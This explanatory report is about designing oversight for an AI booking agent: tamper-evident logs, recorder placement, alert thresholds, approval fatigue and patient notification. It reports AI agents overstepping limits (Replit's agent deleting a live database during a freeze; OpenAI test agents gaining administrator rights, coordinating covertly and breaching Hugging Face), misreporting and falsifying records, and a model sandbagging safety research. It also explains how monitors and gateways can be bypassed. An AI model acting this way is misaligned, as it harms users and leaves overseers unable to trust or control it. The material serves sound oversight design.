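*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype log that returned a 3-kilobyte proof for one of 80 million events, where a classic hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Short proofs also help with privacy. The hospital could give a patient the entry for her own cancellation, with its proof, and she could check it without seeing anything about the other 139 patients.

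An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. The vendor could publish a root on Monday, rewrite an old entry on Tuesday, and publish a new root that matches the rewritten log. Crosby and Wallach therefore add a second kind of proof, which shows that the later log contains everything in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. This proof also needs only a small part of the tree.

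Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, also uses the trees Crosby and Wallach describe (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs*). A site's owner can search the logs for certificates she never requested. A fraudulent certificate can still have a valid inclusion proof, but its issuer can no longer hide it from her.

### What the mathematics does not cover

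A hash protects an entry only from the moment the software computes it. If the software never wrote an entry for appointment 80213, the hash chain is still valid. Sequence numbers reveal the gap if something other than the logging software assigns them. For example, if the booking system numbers every request it accepts and the log jumps from request 5,116 to request 5,118, an auditor knows that one is missing. Logging software that issued its own numbers would give 5,117 to the next event it recorded.

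False entries are a harder problem because a hash chain preserves them along with the true ones. The agent gave "clinic closed" as the reason for all 140 cancellations, and a hash chain would have kept that entry unchanged. False entries found in some agents' transcripts in July 2026 showed that transcripts can be wrong about more than reasons. The remedy is an independent record of the agent's calls, like the copies that Vispute and Kadam's agent can read but not alter.

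Someone can also cut off the end of a log, which leaves a shorter chain with every link intact. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing record, so a log without one is suspect. Sharif's closing record also gives the number of entries and a hash of the whole session. But a crash also leaves a log without a closing record, so a missing one doesn't prove tampering.

Publishing the latest hash regularly limits how much anyone can remove unnoticed. Suppose the hospital publishes a hash every hour, and at 02:50 an intruder deletes everything since 02:10, including the 140 cancellations. The log still matches the hash from 02:00, so nobody notices the deletion. If he had waited until 03:10, the hash from 03:00 would have exposed him. Publishing every minute would shrink the gap to a minute and produce only 46 kilobytes of hashes a day. The hospital should publish even when the agent is idle,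 so that a missing hash shows that the log has stopped.

The last gap is that an operator who holds all the keys can rebuild the whole chain. If the vendor stores each piece of text once, a year of the booking agent's records comes to about 88 gigabytes. A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second could rebuild the chain in about three minutes, with new signatures where needed.

Crosby and Wallach assume this kind of operator. They argue that a log is tamper-evident only if people audit it often, since an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. The operator might also show one version of the log to the hospital and another to the regulator. To detect this, the hospital and the regulator have to compare the hashes they received, or the operator has to publish each hash where both will see it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines write each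 other's latest hashes into their own logs, which two hospitals could do with almost no effort. An outside timestamping service can also sign a hash together with the time, which stops the vendor from backdating a record.

The auditor who has the value 52fb in his email can prove that somebody altered the hospital's records, but he cannot recover the original wording unless another party has a full copy. The hospital's contract could require the vendor to send that party a copy every night.

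### Where to put the recorder

Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach still leaves a choice of places, and each has blind spots.

| Recording point | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's environment | The text sent to the model, any written reasoning, local files and programs | Whether the booking system really made a change; anything after somebody disables the recorder |
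| The gateway that the agent's calls pass through | Every call and reply on that route, including calls that the gateway refuses | Work on the agent's own machine, calls by another route, what a tool did internally |
| The system the agent acts upon | Each accepted change, with old and new values, whoever made it | The notice, the reasoning, calls refused earlier, actions in other systems |

Records kept in the agent's own environment are the most detailed but the least protected. A program the agent can run there may be able to stop the recorder or edit its files, and an intruder who controls the agent probably controls the recorder and its files too. These records are useful for explaining what happened, but a careful investigator will want to confirm them with evidence from elsewhere.

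A gateway is safer because the agent can use it but cannot change it. The booking agent needs one gateway on its route to the model, to record the notice as the model received it, and another on its route to the tools, to record the search and the cancellations. A gateway can also record each call before forwarding it, and block any call it cannot record. These safeguards work only if the agent cannot bypass the gateways. If it finds a database password in an old file and connects directly, the gateway records nothing.

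The booking database has the best evidence of what changed because it records changes made by every route. But it shows only that booking 80213 was cancelled, and the entry would look the same whether the agent misread a notice or the patient phoned to cancel.

Most large databases can already keep a history of changes, so a hospital with money for one new recorder should usually put it at the gateway. The hospital can then compare the gateway and database records every night to find discrepancies that neither would show alone. For example, if the gateway passed 140 cancellations and the database shows 152 under the agent's account, twelve took another route or came from somebody else.

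Sharif's draft lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records. For other agents, it recommends an independent recorder with its own signing key, arguing that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. The software has no such incentive, but the company that runs it may have a strong one. If the vendor runs both the agent and the gateway, the engineer who removed the limit may be able to edit both sets of records. The hospital should run the gateway itself or receive the gateway's records as they are written.

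### The Post Office's Horizon records

The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people using computer records that they could not effectively challenge. The records came from Horizon, a conventional accounting system for Post Office branches, built and run by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran many of the branches had to cover the shortfalls Horizon showed. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) gives an estimate of 736 people prosecuted by the Post Office between 2000 and 2014. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* gives a figure of around 1,000 wrongly prosecuted, which probably includes cases brought by other authorities.

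Fewer than 600 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. The High Court's *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019) examines the computer system at length. Fujitsu kept an audit store, designed so that each record could be written only once but read many times. It was the only source that recorded the keys staff pressed in each branch, and the judge considered it the best available evidence of what had happened.

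The Post Office used management reports to decide how to handle a discrepancy, without consulting the full audit data. Some of these reports came from the Credence system, whose timestamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young found that several users could change Credence reports without a documented request or approval. To see the audit data, the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds per request above a yearly allowance.

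A dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows the difference between the two sources. A customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09, and according to Credence, the subpostmaster reversed the payment. He denied it but paid the Post Office the £76.09, and hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. If the subpostmaster had let the matter drop, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

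Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts from outside the branch, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. An inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted this only after Richard Roll, a former employee, described it in his evidence. The Post Office could also insert transactions, but only from inside a branch.

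Poor records make it uncertain how often Fujitsu's staff used these powers. No logs of privileged users existed before 2009. Until July 2015 the logs showed when someone logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The experts on both sides agreed that even the later logs were of little use on this point, but they found that staff had used one powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or roughly once every working day.

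The Post Office needed a log of what Fujitsu's staff did, stored where they could not alter it, and someone to read it. A hash chain on the audit store would not have solved the problem, because it would probably have preserved an inserted transaction under the subpostmaster's name. Sequence checks would have helped with the gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store, another fault that the judgment mentions.

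Subpostmasters had far less to work with. They could look up their own transactions for 42 days, later extended to 60, and print them on till rolls. In an earlier trial, a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show the length of one day's roll from a busy branch. Subpostmasters could not record a dispute in Horizon and had to telephone a helpline. They also lacked Fujitsu's records of known errors. According to the Post Office Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a document from the Post Office's files, the Post Office first denied that these error logs existed, then called them irrelevant, and finally claimed it did not control them. Fujitsu handed over another 5,000 logs in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

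The Post Office's expert witness used averages to defend Horizon. Branches had produced about 3 million monthly accounts, so a bug that occurred 16 times had only a few chances in a million of affecting a given branch in a given month. He calculated that Horizon would need about 50,000 such bugs for there to be even a one-in-ten chance that one had caused a claimant a £1,000 loss in a particular month.

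The judge rejected this calculation, partly because it assumed that Fujitsu had found every occurrence of every bug, when one had gone undiscovered for five years. The calculation also gives the risk for a branch picked at random, whereas the claimants had come forward because their accounts showed shortfalls they could not explain. A vendor could make the same mistake by answering a patient's complaint about one appointment with the agent's average accuracy, when only the record of that appointment can settle the complaint.

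The High Court found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 replacement was only slightly better. Until 2017 there was a material risk that the system had caused a branch's shortfall. The Post Office should have consulted the audit data whenever it had a serious dispute with a subpostmaster, especially in criminal cases, even though Fujitsu charged for it.

In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal then heard criminal appeals by 42 people prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. It quashed 39 of the convictions because, Guildhall Chambers explain, a fair trial had been impossible and the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the judges called the failures of disclosure and investigation "egregious".

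By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The public inquiry is still unfinished. Its chair said in July that the remaining five volumes of his report were some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

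If a vendor holds the only full traces and charges the hospital for each retrieval, the hospital is in much the same position as the Post Office was with Fujitsu. The hospital's contract should guarantee free access to the trace in any dispute. A patient who contests a record can't see the trace herself, so she should be able to make the hospital look at it.

### Costs, and the right to erasure

Hashing the records takes little storage or processing power. One 32-byte hash for each of the booking agent's 24,000 daily model calls takes up 768 kilobytes a day. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, while the agent makes one model call every 3.6 seconds on average.

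Staff time costs more, because somebody has to look after the signing keys, run the checks and investigate each failure. Many failures will have innocent causes, such as a crash that leaves an entry half-written, and staff who see one every week may stop investigating them. Agents that work in parallel are also hard to record in a chain, which needs a single order of events. Sharif's draft gives each parallel path its own chain and links it to the parent.

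A more serious objection is that permanent records conflict with data protection law. Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances. The exceptions include data needed to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, so the hospital could probably keep the trace of a disputed cancellation. It could not rely on them to keep every patient's details for ever.

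The usual solution is to make only the hashes permanent. The hospital keeps the text in ordinary storage, puts its hash in the chain, and can later delete the text without breaking any link. This is a good solution, but the hospital has to plan for it when it designs the log. A plain hash is weak protection for a short text such as a date, so the software should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, store the number with the text, and delete both together.

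The hospital also has to store and hash each appointment separately. If the trace stores the list of 140 appointments as one piece, erasing one patient's data means deleting the evidence for the other 139.

Erasure can also serve as an excuse for tampering. In Sharif's draft, a "tombstone" replaces a deleted record and carries the original's hash, so a checker will accept the altered link. But the next entry contains the hash of the original record, so nothing in the chain protects the tombstone's wording. The vendor's engineer could delete the April entry, give data protection as the reason, and leave a chain that passes the check. The hospital can prevent this by requiring each erasure to have a new entry that states who approved it and why, and by publishing the next hash as usual.

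Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger safeguard for routine deletion. Their tree can carry labels, such as an expiry date for each entry, so the operator can prove that it deleted only entries the agreed rule allowed.

None of these methods can recover the deleted text. If the hospital erases a patient's entry and she sues a year later, the remaining hash can confirm that a copy someone else kept matches the original, provided the random number also survives. If nobody kept a copy, the court can learn from the hash only that an entry once existed.

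## Alerting the people who oversee the system

Tamper-evident records of the 140 cancellations are useful only once someone looks at them. The bookings manager might learn of the error from an automated monitor, an approval request, the agent's own report, a routine review of its work or a complaint. Each misses different errors, so she needs several.

### Five ways to learn of an error

An automated monitor checks the agent's tasks and sends an alert when one looks wrong. It may apply a fixed rule, such as a limit on cancellations per notice, or use a second AI model to read the trace. Monitors tend to miss errors that resemble ordinary work. For example, a rule that counts cancellations misses a single wrong cancellation.

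An approval request makes the agent wait until the manager agrees to an action, so she can prevent an error instead of repairing it. But she gets no request for actions the agent is allowed to take without asking, and the requests she does get may not show her what is wrong. For example, "Cancel 140 appointments? Reason: clinic closed" looks sensible to anyone who hasn't read the notice.

The agent's own report comes with every task and takes almost no extra effort to produce. But if the agent has misread a notice, it will normally repeat the mistake in its report.

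Routine review can find errors that nobody thought to monitor for, but it is slow. Suppose two of the agent's 2,000 daily tasks go seriously wrong, and a clerk reads 20 randomly chosen tasks a day for ten minutes each. This takes her three hours and 20 minutes a day, and she finds a serious error about once every 50 days. If she started with the longest lists of cancellations, she would find some errors sooner but miss a wrong cancellation that occurs on its own, as the counting rule does.

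People who complain have information that the hospital's software lacks. A receptionist at the eye clinic, for example, can see that it is open. But people complain only about harm they notice, and usually after it has happened. A patient whose follow-up appointment disappears may assume that her doctor no longer needs to see her. Somebody also has to take the complaint seriously. Subpostmasters complained about Horizon for years while the Post Office kept blaming them for the shortfalls.

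### The arithmetic of alerts

Serious errors are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Take a sensitive monitor that detects 90% of the seriously wrong tasks and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. Each day it produces

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alerts

1,998 × 0.02 = 40 false alarms

About 42 alerts arrive, and some 4% of them are real. In general, if *b* is the share of tasks that go wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

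share of alerts that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Because *b* is only 0.001, the share of alerts that are real depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Detecting every error would raise that share from 4.3% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 8.3%.

The vendor could make the monitor more selective, so that it detects only 60% of the errors but raises false alarms on 0.2% of the other tasks. Or the vendor could run two sensitive monitors and send an alert only when both flag the same task. The table assumes that a clerk needs ten minutes to check each alert and the two monitors make their mistakes independently.

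| | One sensitive monitor | One selective monitor | Two sensitive monitors that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Alerts a day | 42 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Share that are real | 4% | 23% | 67% |
| Serious errors missed a day | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Staff time a day | 7 hours | 52 minutes | 24 minutes |

The sensitive monitor takes up a clerk's whole working day. It takes about six hours more than the selective one and catches 0.6 more errors, or roughly ten hours of work for each extra error. That is worthwhile for an error like the misread notice, since ringing the 140 patients would take nearly 12 hours and some of them might miss their treatment, but not for a routine check-up moved to the wrong day.

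This comparison also assumes that the clerk recognises every real alert she sees. After weeks in which 96% of alerts are false, she may miss some. If she recognises fewer than two thirds of the real alerts from the sensitive monitor, she catches fewer than 1.2 errors a day, and the hospital would do better with the selective monitor and a clerk who still reads carefully.

Two monitors that must agree look better than the selective monitor in every row, but only because their errors are assumed to be independent. Two language models that read the same notice may well misread it in the same way, so the second monitor should use different evidence. For example, it could count the appointments on each day of the supposed closure and object if staff had already cleared one of those days.

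### When people stop looking

Hospitals have this problem with patient monitors. Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms over 31 days in five intensive care units in San Francisco. They examined 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues studied video from a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Busy shifts might explain part of that, since they bring more alarms and leave nurses less time. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and patients died in 80 of them.

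People who get many approval requests similarly stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

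Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would accept them too, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

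Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it allowed. Adding human approval to the automated check would therefore have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

There are reasons to discount these results. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product, replacing most approval requests with the automated check. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to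 dismiss, and it fits what Bonafide found among nurses.

Many users have turned off some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. An organisation that counts human approval as a safeguard should check how often people still give it.

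People review some approval requests more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, but they show that people read the plans. This suggests that the booking agent should ask for approval once per notice, and only when the list of appointments is long. The request should show the wording of the notice next to its consequences: "Eye clinic closed Monday. Appointments to cancel: Monday 0, Tuesday to Friday 140." A clerk could see the error from that alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

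### What an agent reports about itself

An agent can report only the errors it detects, and even its account of a known error can be wrong, as a software entrepreneur found in July 2025. Self-reporting may still appeal when staff tire of alerts, because the agent has processed the notice and the search results and works overnight.

Fortune (2025) reports that while Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's programming agent, it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze on changes. Lemkin's posts suggest that he noticed something wrong himself. When he questioned the agent, it reported that it had run commands without authorisation and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

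The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It claimed that the rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback also reverses database changes. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. The agent's confession probably made its other claims convincing, because people tend to trust someone who has just admitted a serious mistake.

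Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data and reports and made false statements about a software test. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving the rollback, and neither change depends on what the agent reports.

Newer evidence gives little reason to rely on agents' disclosures. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in more than a third of programming agents' reports. Agents may also falsify the record itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports false entries in about 7% of the transcripts examined from the Hugging Face incident, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. In November 2026 OpenAI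 reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

Agents also report problems that don't exist. In the *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* trials, they did so at a rate of 26.8%. If the booking agent did the same, and caught as few of the real problems as those agents did, it would send 537 alerts a day, of which about one would be real. Checking a day's alerts at ten minutes each would take 89 hours.

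An open question such as "Did anything go wrong?" is therefore a poor way to find errors. The hospital would learn more by requiring the agent to copy the closing dates word for word from the notice. Ordinary software could then compare "Monday" with the dates of the search, so nobody would need to trust the agent's assessment of its own work.

### The alerts in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had read several warnings by then, but they did not understand how the warnings were connected, and no rule required them to stop the agents.

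Employees, rather than a monitor, noticed the earliest sign of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the alerts in early July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

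On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and saw that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, but the report gives no reason. Responders may have thought the activity was innocent because a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, but coming from a test did not make it permissible.

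Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the same service made it unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that the agents had obtained administrator rights. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July without dealing with the behaviour that had broken the service. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

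The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The company's alerts also had weaknesses. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, a co-author of a post-mortem on the attack says the early probes were each too minor to reach the threshold for escalation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that several security layers produced signals, but the signals' priority did not rise as it should have.

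The two booking monitors show why combining such signals matters. An alert from a monitor that detects 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 2% of other tasks multiplies the odds of an error by 45. If one task in 1,000 contains an error, that alert raises the probability of an error to about 4%, and a reasonable person might ignore it. A second, independent alert of the same quality about the same task multiplies the odds by 45 again and raises the probability to 67%. If the two alerts go to different people, each person may reasonably ignore the one they see.

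The combination eventually worked at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI model that sorts security alerts helped to connect the signals. Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The company published the disclosure on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents had attacked it.

For OpenAI, that disclosure was an outside complaint that did not name the attacker. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company connected the attack with the agents that had taken over an OpenAI service less than two weeks earlier.

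OpenAI's monitoring produced another alert on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, about unusual activity by accounts linked to the same internal service. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigators knew the attacker had obtained them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

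22 days passed between the June alert and the one that led OpenAI to stop the agents. All three of the company's alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, and somebody was evidently on call on 27 June. But Hugging Face has since changed its system to page a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

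OpenAI's main remedy is wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. These monitors did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and used what it learned to improve the monitors, so they should do better on this case than on a new one. The page would also have gone to people like those who let the run continue in June.

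For that reason, OpenAI's new rules on how to respond may matter more than the monitors. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. In June, the run would continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a severe case could run for an hour after detection, far less than the five and a half hours of 19 July.

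### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

The hospital can make the same decisions in advance for its booking agent. It needs to sort alerts by severity, name the person who answers each kind, and decide what the software does until that person responds.

| Level | Example | Who gets the alert | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | More than 40 cancellations from one notice | Duty manager, by phone | 15 minutes | The agent cannot cancel anything until a manager restores its permission |
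| Same day | One cancelled scan with no replacement date | Named bookings clerk | 2 working hours | The alert goes to the clerk's deputy, then to the clinic |
| Weekly | More questions than usual from patients about moved appointments | Bookings manager | Next weekly review | The head of outpatients sees it on a list of overdue items |

Severity should depend on how soon the harm becomes hard to undo, as well as on how many people it affects. The 140 cancellations are for the following week, so staff could reverse them at eight in the morning with little loss. A single wrong cancellation for eight that morning couldn't wait. The 140 cancellations are still urgent, because an agent that misreads one notice may misread another in the six hours before anyone arrives.

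Repeated alerts should also raise the urgency level. Three "same day" alerts from one task within an hour should become an urgent one, and each new alert should show earlier alerts about the same agent or system. If OpenAI's responders on 5 July had seen the May observation and the June alert on one screen, they would have been more likely to recognise a pattern. OpenAI is now drawing up a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including attempts to get round technical limits and unauthorised coordination between separate runs.

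A named person has to answer each alert, because one sent to a shared inbox may go unread for months, as surgical referrals did at Canterbury Hospital, when each member of the team can assume that someone else is dealing with it. Keeping someone on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four to five full-time staff before holidays and sickness, and no hospital will pay for that to watch a booking agent. A hospital could instead send the agent's urgent alerts to a manager who is already on call, provided that they are rare. The manager could tolerate one false page a month, but would soon turn off his phone if he received the sensitive monitor's 42 alerts a day.

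The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. The post-mortem that SANS summarises recommends that organisations name a human owner for each agent and grant in advance the authority to shut it down. A manager who has to wake the head of IT at three in the morning for permission will hesitate, particularly if he thinks the alert is probably false. The hospital should put in writing that nobody will blame him for a needless stop.

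The duty manager should also be able to stop as little of the system as the problem allows. If he can only switch off the whole agent, patients also lose the booking service, which gives him a reason not to act. A control that removes only the agent's permission to cancel appointments would make the decision easier. It should take effect before the next cancellation and list those already made, so that staff don't have to work out which of the 140 went through.

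Someone also needs to be responsible for approving a restart. Otherwise, the person with the longest backlog will usually decide that the agent is safe. OpenAI's tests resumed two days after the alert of 5 July, before the leaders of the response understood what the agents had been doing. The company now intends to specify who can approve a restart, as well as who can stop a run. The hospital might let the duty manager stop the agent on suspicion, but require the bookings manager to see an explanation of the error before the agent cancels anything again.

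The system needs a default for when the duty manager does not answer. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. For long lists, the hospital could go further and have the software block the agent before paging anyone. The agent received the notice at 02:14 and was cancelling appointments by 02:16, so no manager could have answered quickly enough to prevent the error. A limit that held the 41st cancellation would have protected 100 patients while the software paged the manager.

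How well an automatic stop works depends on the rule that triggers it. If every alert from the sensitive monitor stopped the agent, it would stop about every 34 minutes, and the staff would soon find a way to disable the mechanism. A limit on cancellations per notice would trigger far less often, and a clerk could check each case by reading one notice. The hospital should reserve automatic stops for rules like that and send the monitor's vaguer alerts to a person.

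## Telling the people affected

After the duty manager stops the agent, the 140 patients still don't know that it has cancelled their appointments. To tell them, the hospital has to find everyone the error affected, choose a channel they use, send a message they can act on, check that they received it, and follow up with those who did not.

### Finding and reaching 140 patients

The list of patients should come from the booking database, because the agent's summary may be incomplete. A clerk searches for every appointment that the agent's account changed from "booked" to "cancelled" after 02:14 on 10 June. She then adds others affected whom the database does not list, such as the charity that cancelled Thursday's minibus, an interpreter, a daughter who looks after her father's appointments, and anyone the clinic has already offered one of the empty slots.

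Listing everyone affected can take months, and an organisation may wrongly wait for the complete list before telling anyone. In March 2025 a former contractor to the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that the authority disclosed this more than six months later, after analysts had checked over 12,000 rows and found that up to 3,000 people were affected. The authority explained that it wanted to contact every person "accurately and completely". But it could have written to the people in the first thousand rows while the analysts read the rest. The hospital should likewise contact the patients due on Tuesday without waiting to work out which interpreters to ring.

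Sometimes a supplier has the information needed to identify the people affected. In 2025, an intruder copied data about OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. Mixpanel told OpenAI about the theft on 9 November but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November (Shrivastava, 2025, *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*). For those 16 days, OpenAI probably could not tell which customers to warn.

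The best channel depends on how soon the patient has to act. A letter posted on Wednesday might arrive after the weekend, too late for a Tuesday appointment. A message in the hospital's app reaches only people who open the app. Text messages are quick and suit most patients, but staff should ring anyone who has no mobile phone or may have trouble reading the message.

A phone company's "delivered" receipt shows that the phone received the text, but not that the patient read it, so the hospital should ask for a reply. If it sends the texts at ten and 85 of the 140 patients have replied by eleven, staff have 55 left to ring. At five minutes a call, three clerks would finish shortly after half past twelve, within the hospital's four-hour limit.

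Some patients will not answer the phone either. The clinic should restore their appointments anyway and keep the slots free. If one of them does not arrive, a clerk should call her that day, because she may have seen that her appointment was missing from the app and assumed the clinic no longer wanted her. The later explanation should go to all 140 patients, including those who attended without noticing the error.

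### A poor notice and a good one

Many organisations would send something like this:

> Dear patient, due to a system issue on 10/06, some outpatient appointments may have been impacted. Please log in to your account to check the status of your bookings. We take the quality of our service very seriously and apologise for any inconvenience. This mailbox is not monitored.

The hospital could send this instead:

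> Eastfield Hospital: our automated booking system cancelled your appointment for Thursday 18 June at 10.20 by mistake. We are sorry. We have restored it, so please come as planned. Your other appointments have not changed. Reply YES if you can come or NO if you need another date. If you don't reply by 11, we will ring you today. To speak to someone, call the number on your appointment letter. We will write by 3 July to explain what went wrong.

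The good notice gives the patient her own date and time, while the poor one leaves her to work out whether she is affected, and many patients will assume that they are not. By ten o'clock the manager has confirmed that the clinic is open, so she has no reason to write "may have". Companies often hedge in this way. In 2019 Yixin Zou and colleagues analysed 161 data breach notices sent to American consumers and found that many were hard to read and played down the chance that the reader was affected. A sender should admit uncertainty where it exists, but in this case only the cause is uncertain.

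The two notices also give different instructions. A patient who follows the poor notice and logs in might find an appointment missing without explanation, or restored with no sign that anything had happened. From the good notice, she learns in one sentence what to do, and she can reply with a single word. She also learns what she doesn't need to do. OpenAI's notice about the Mixpanel theft did this well. Shrivastava lists both the data that was exposed and the data that was not, and reports that customers did not need to change their passwords.

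A patient told of a "system issue" could take it to mean anything from a power cut to a doctor's decision to discharge her. If the message is "Our automated booking system cancelled your appointment by mistake", she knows that she did nothing wrong and that the cancellation had no medical reason. Most patients don't need to know more about the AI on the first day, but the hospital commits to a date for a further explanation, so patients who want one know when to complain if it hasn't arrived.

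The message gives the telephone number from her appointment letter and contains no link, because criminals also send texts that claim to come from hospitals. It also leaves out the name of the clinic, because somebody else might see her phone. This matters little for an eye clinic, but the hospital will probably use the same template for its sexual health clinic, where privacy matters much more.

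### Whether people read notices and act on them

Few experiments have tested notices of automated decisions, so the closest evidence comes from court papers, appointment reminders and data breaches.

The wording of a notice can change what people do when they have something to lose soon. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah studied the summons that New York police hand out for minor offences. A redesigned form, which put the date and place of the hearing at the top and made clear the consequences of missing it, reduced failures to appear by 13%. Text messages reduced them by 21% in a separate randomised trial. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues ran a trial that varied one sentence in the text reminders a London hospital trust sent to 10,111 outpatients. Patients who got the standard wording missed 11.1% of appointments, compared with 8.4% for those told what a missed appointment costs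 the health service.

These are useful gains, but most people in both studies would have turned up anyway, and a better notice changed the behaviour of only a few in every hundred.

Breach notices have a weaker effect, probably because the danger is remote and the remedy is tedious. In 2021 Peter Mayer and colleagues showed 413 people up to three breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches. The study could not distinguish people who had never received a notice from those who had ignored or forgotten one.

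People who know about a breach often take no action. Sruti Bhagavatula and colleagues studied the browsing records of 249 people, 63 of whom had accounts on sites that had announced a breach. Only 21 of the 63 changed their password on the affected site, about eight of them within three months. The sample is small, but the records are better evidence than a survey because they don't rely on people remembering or admitting what they did.

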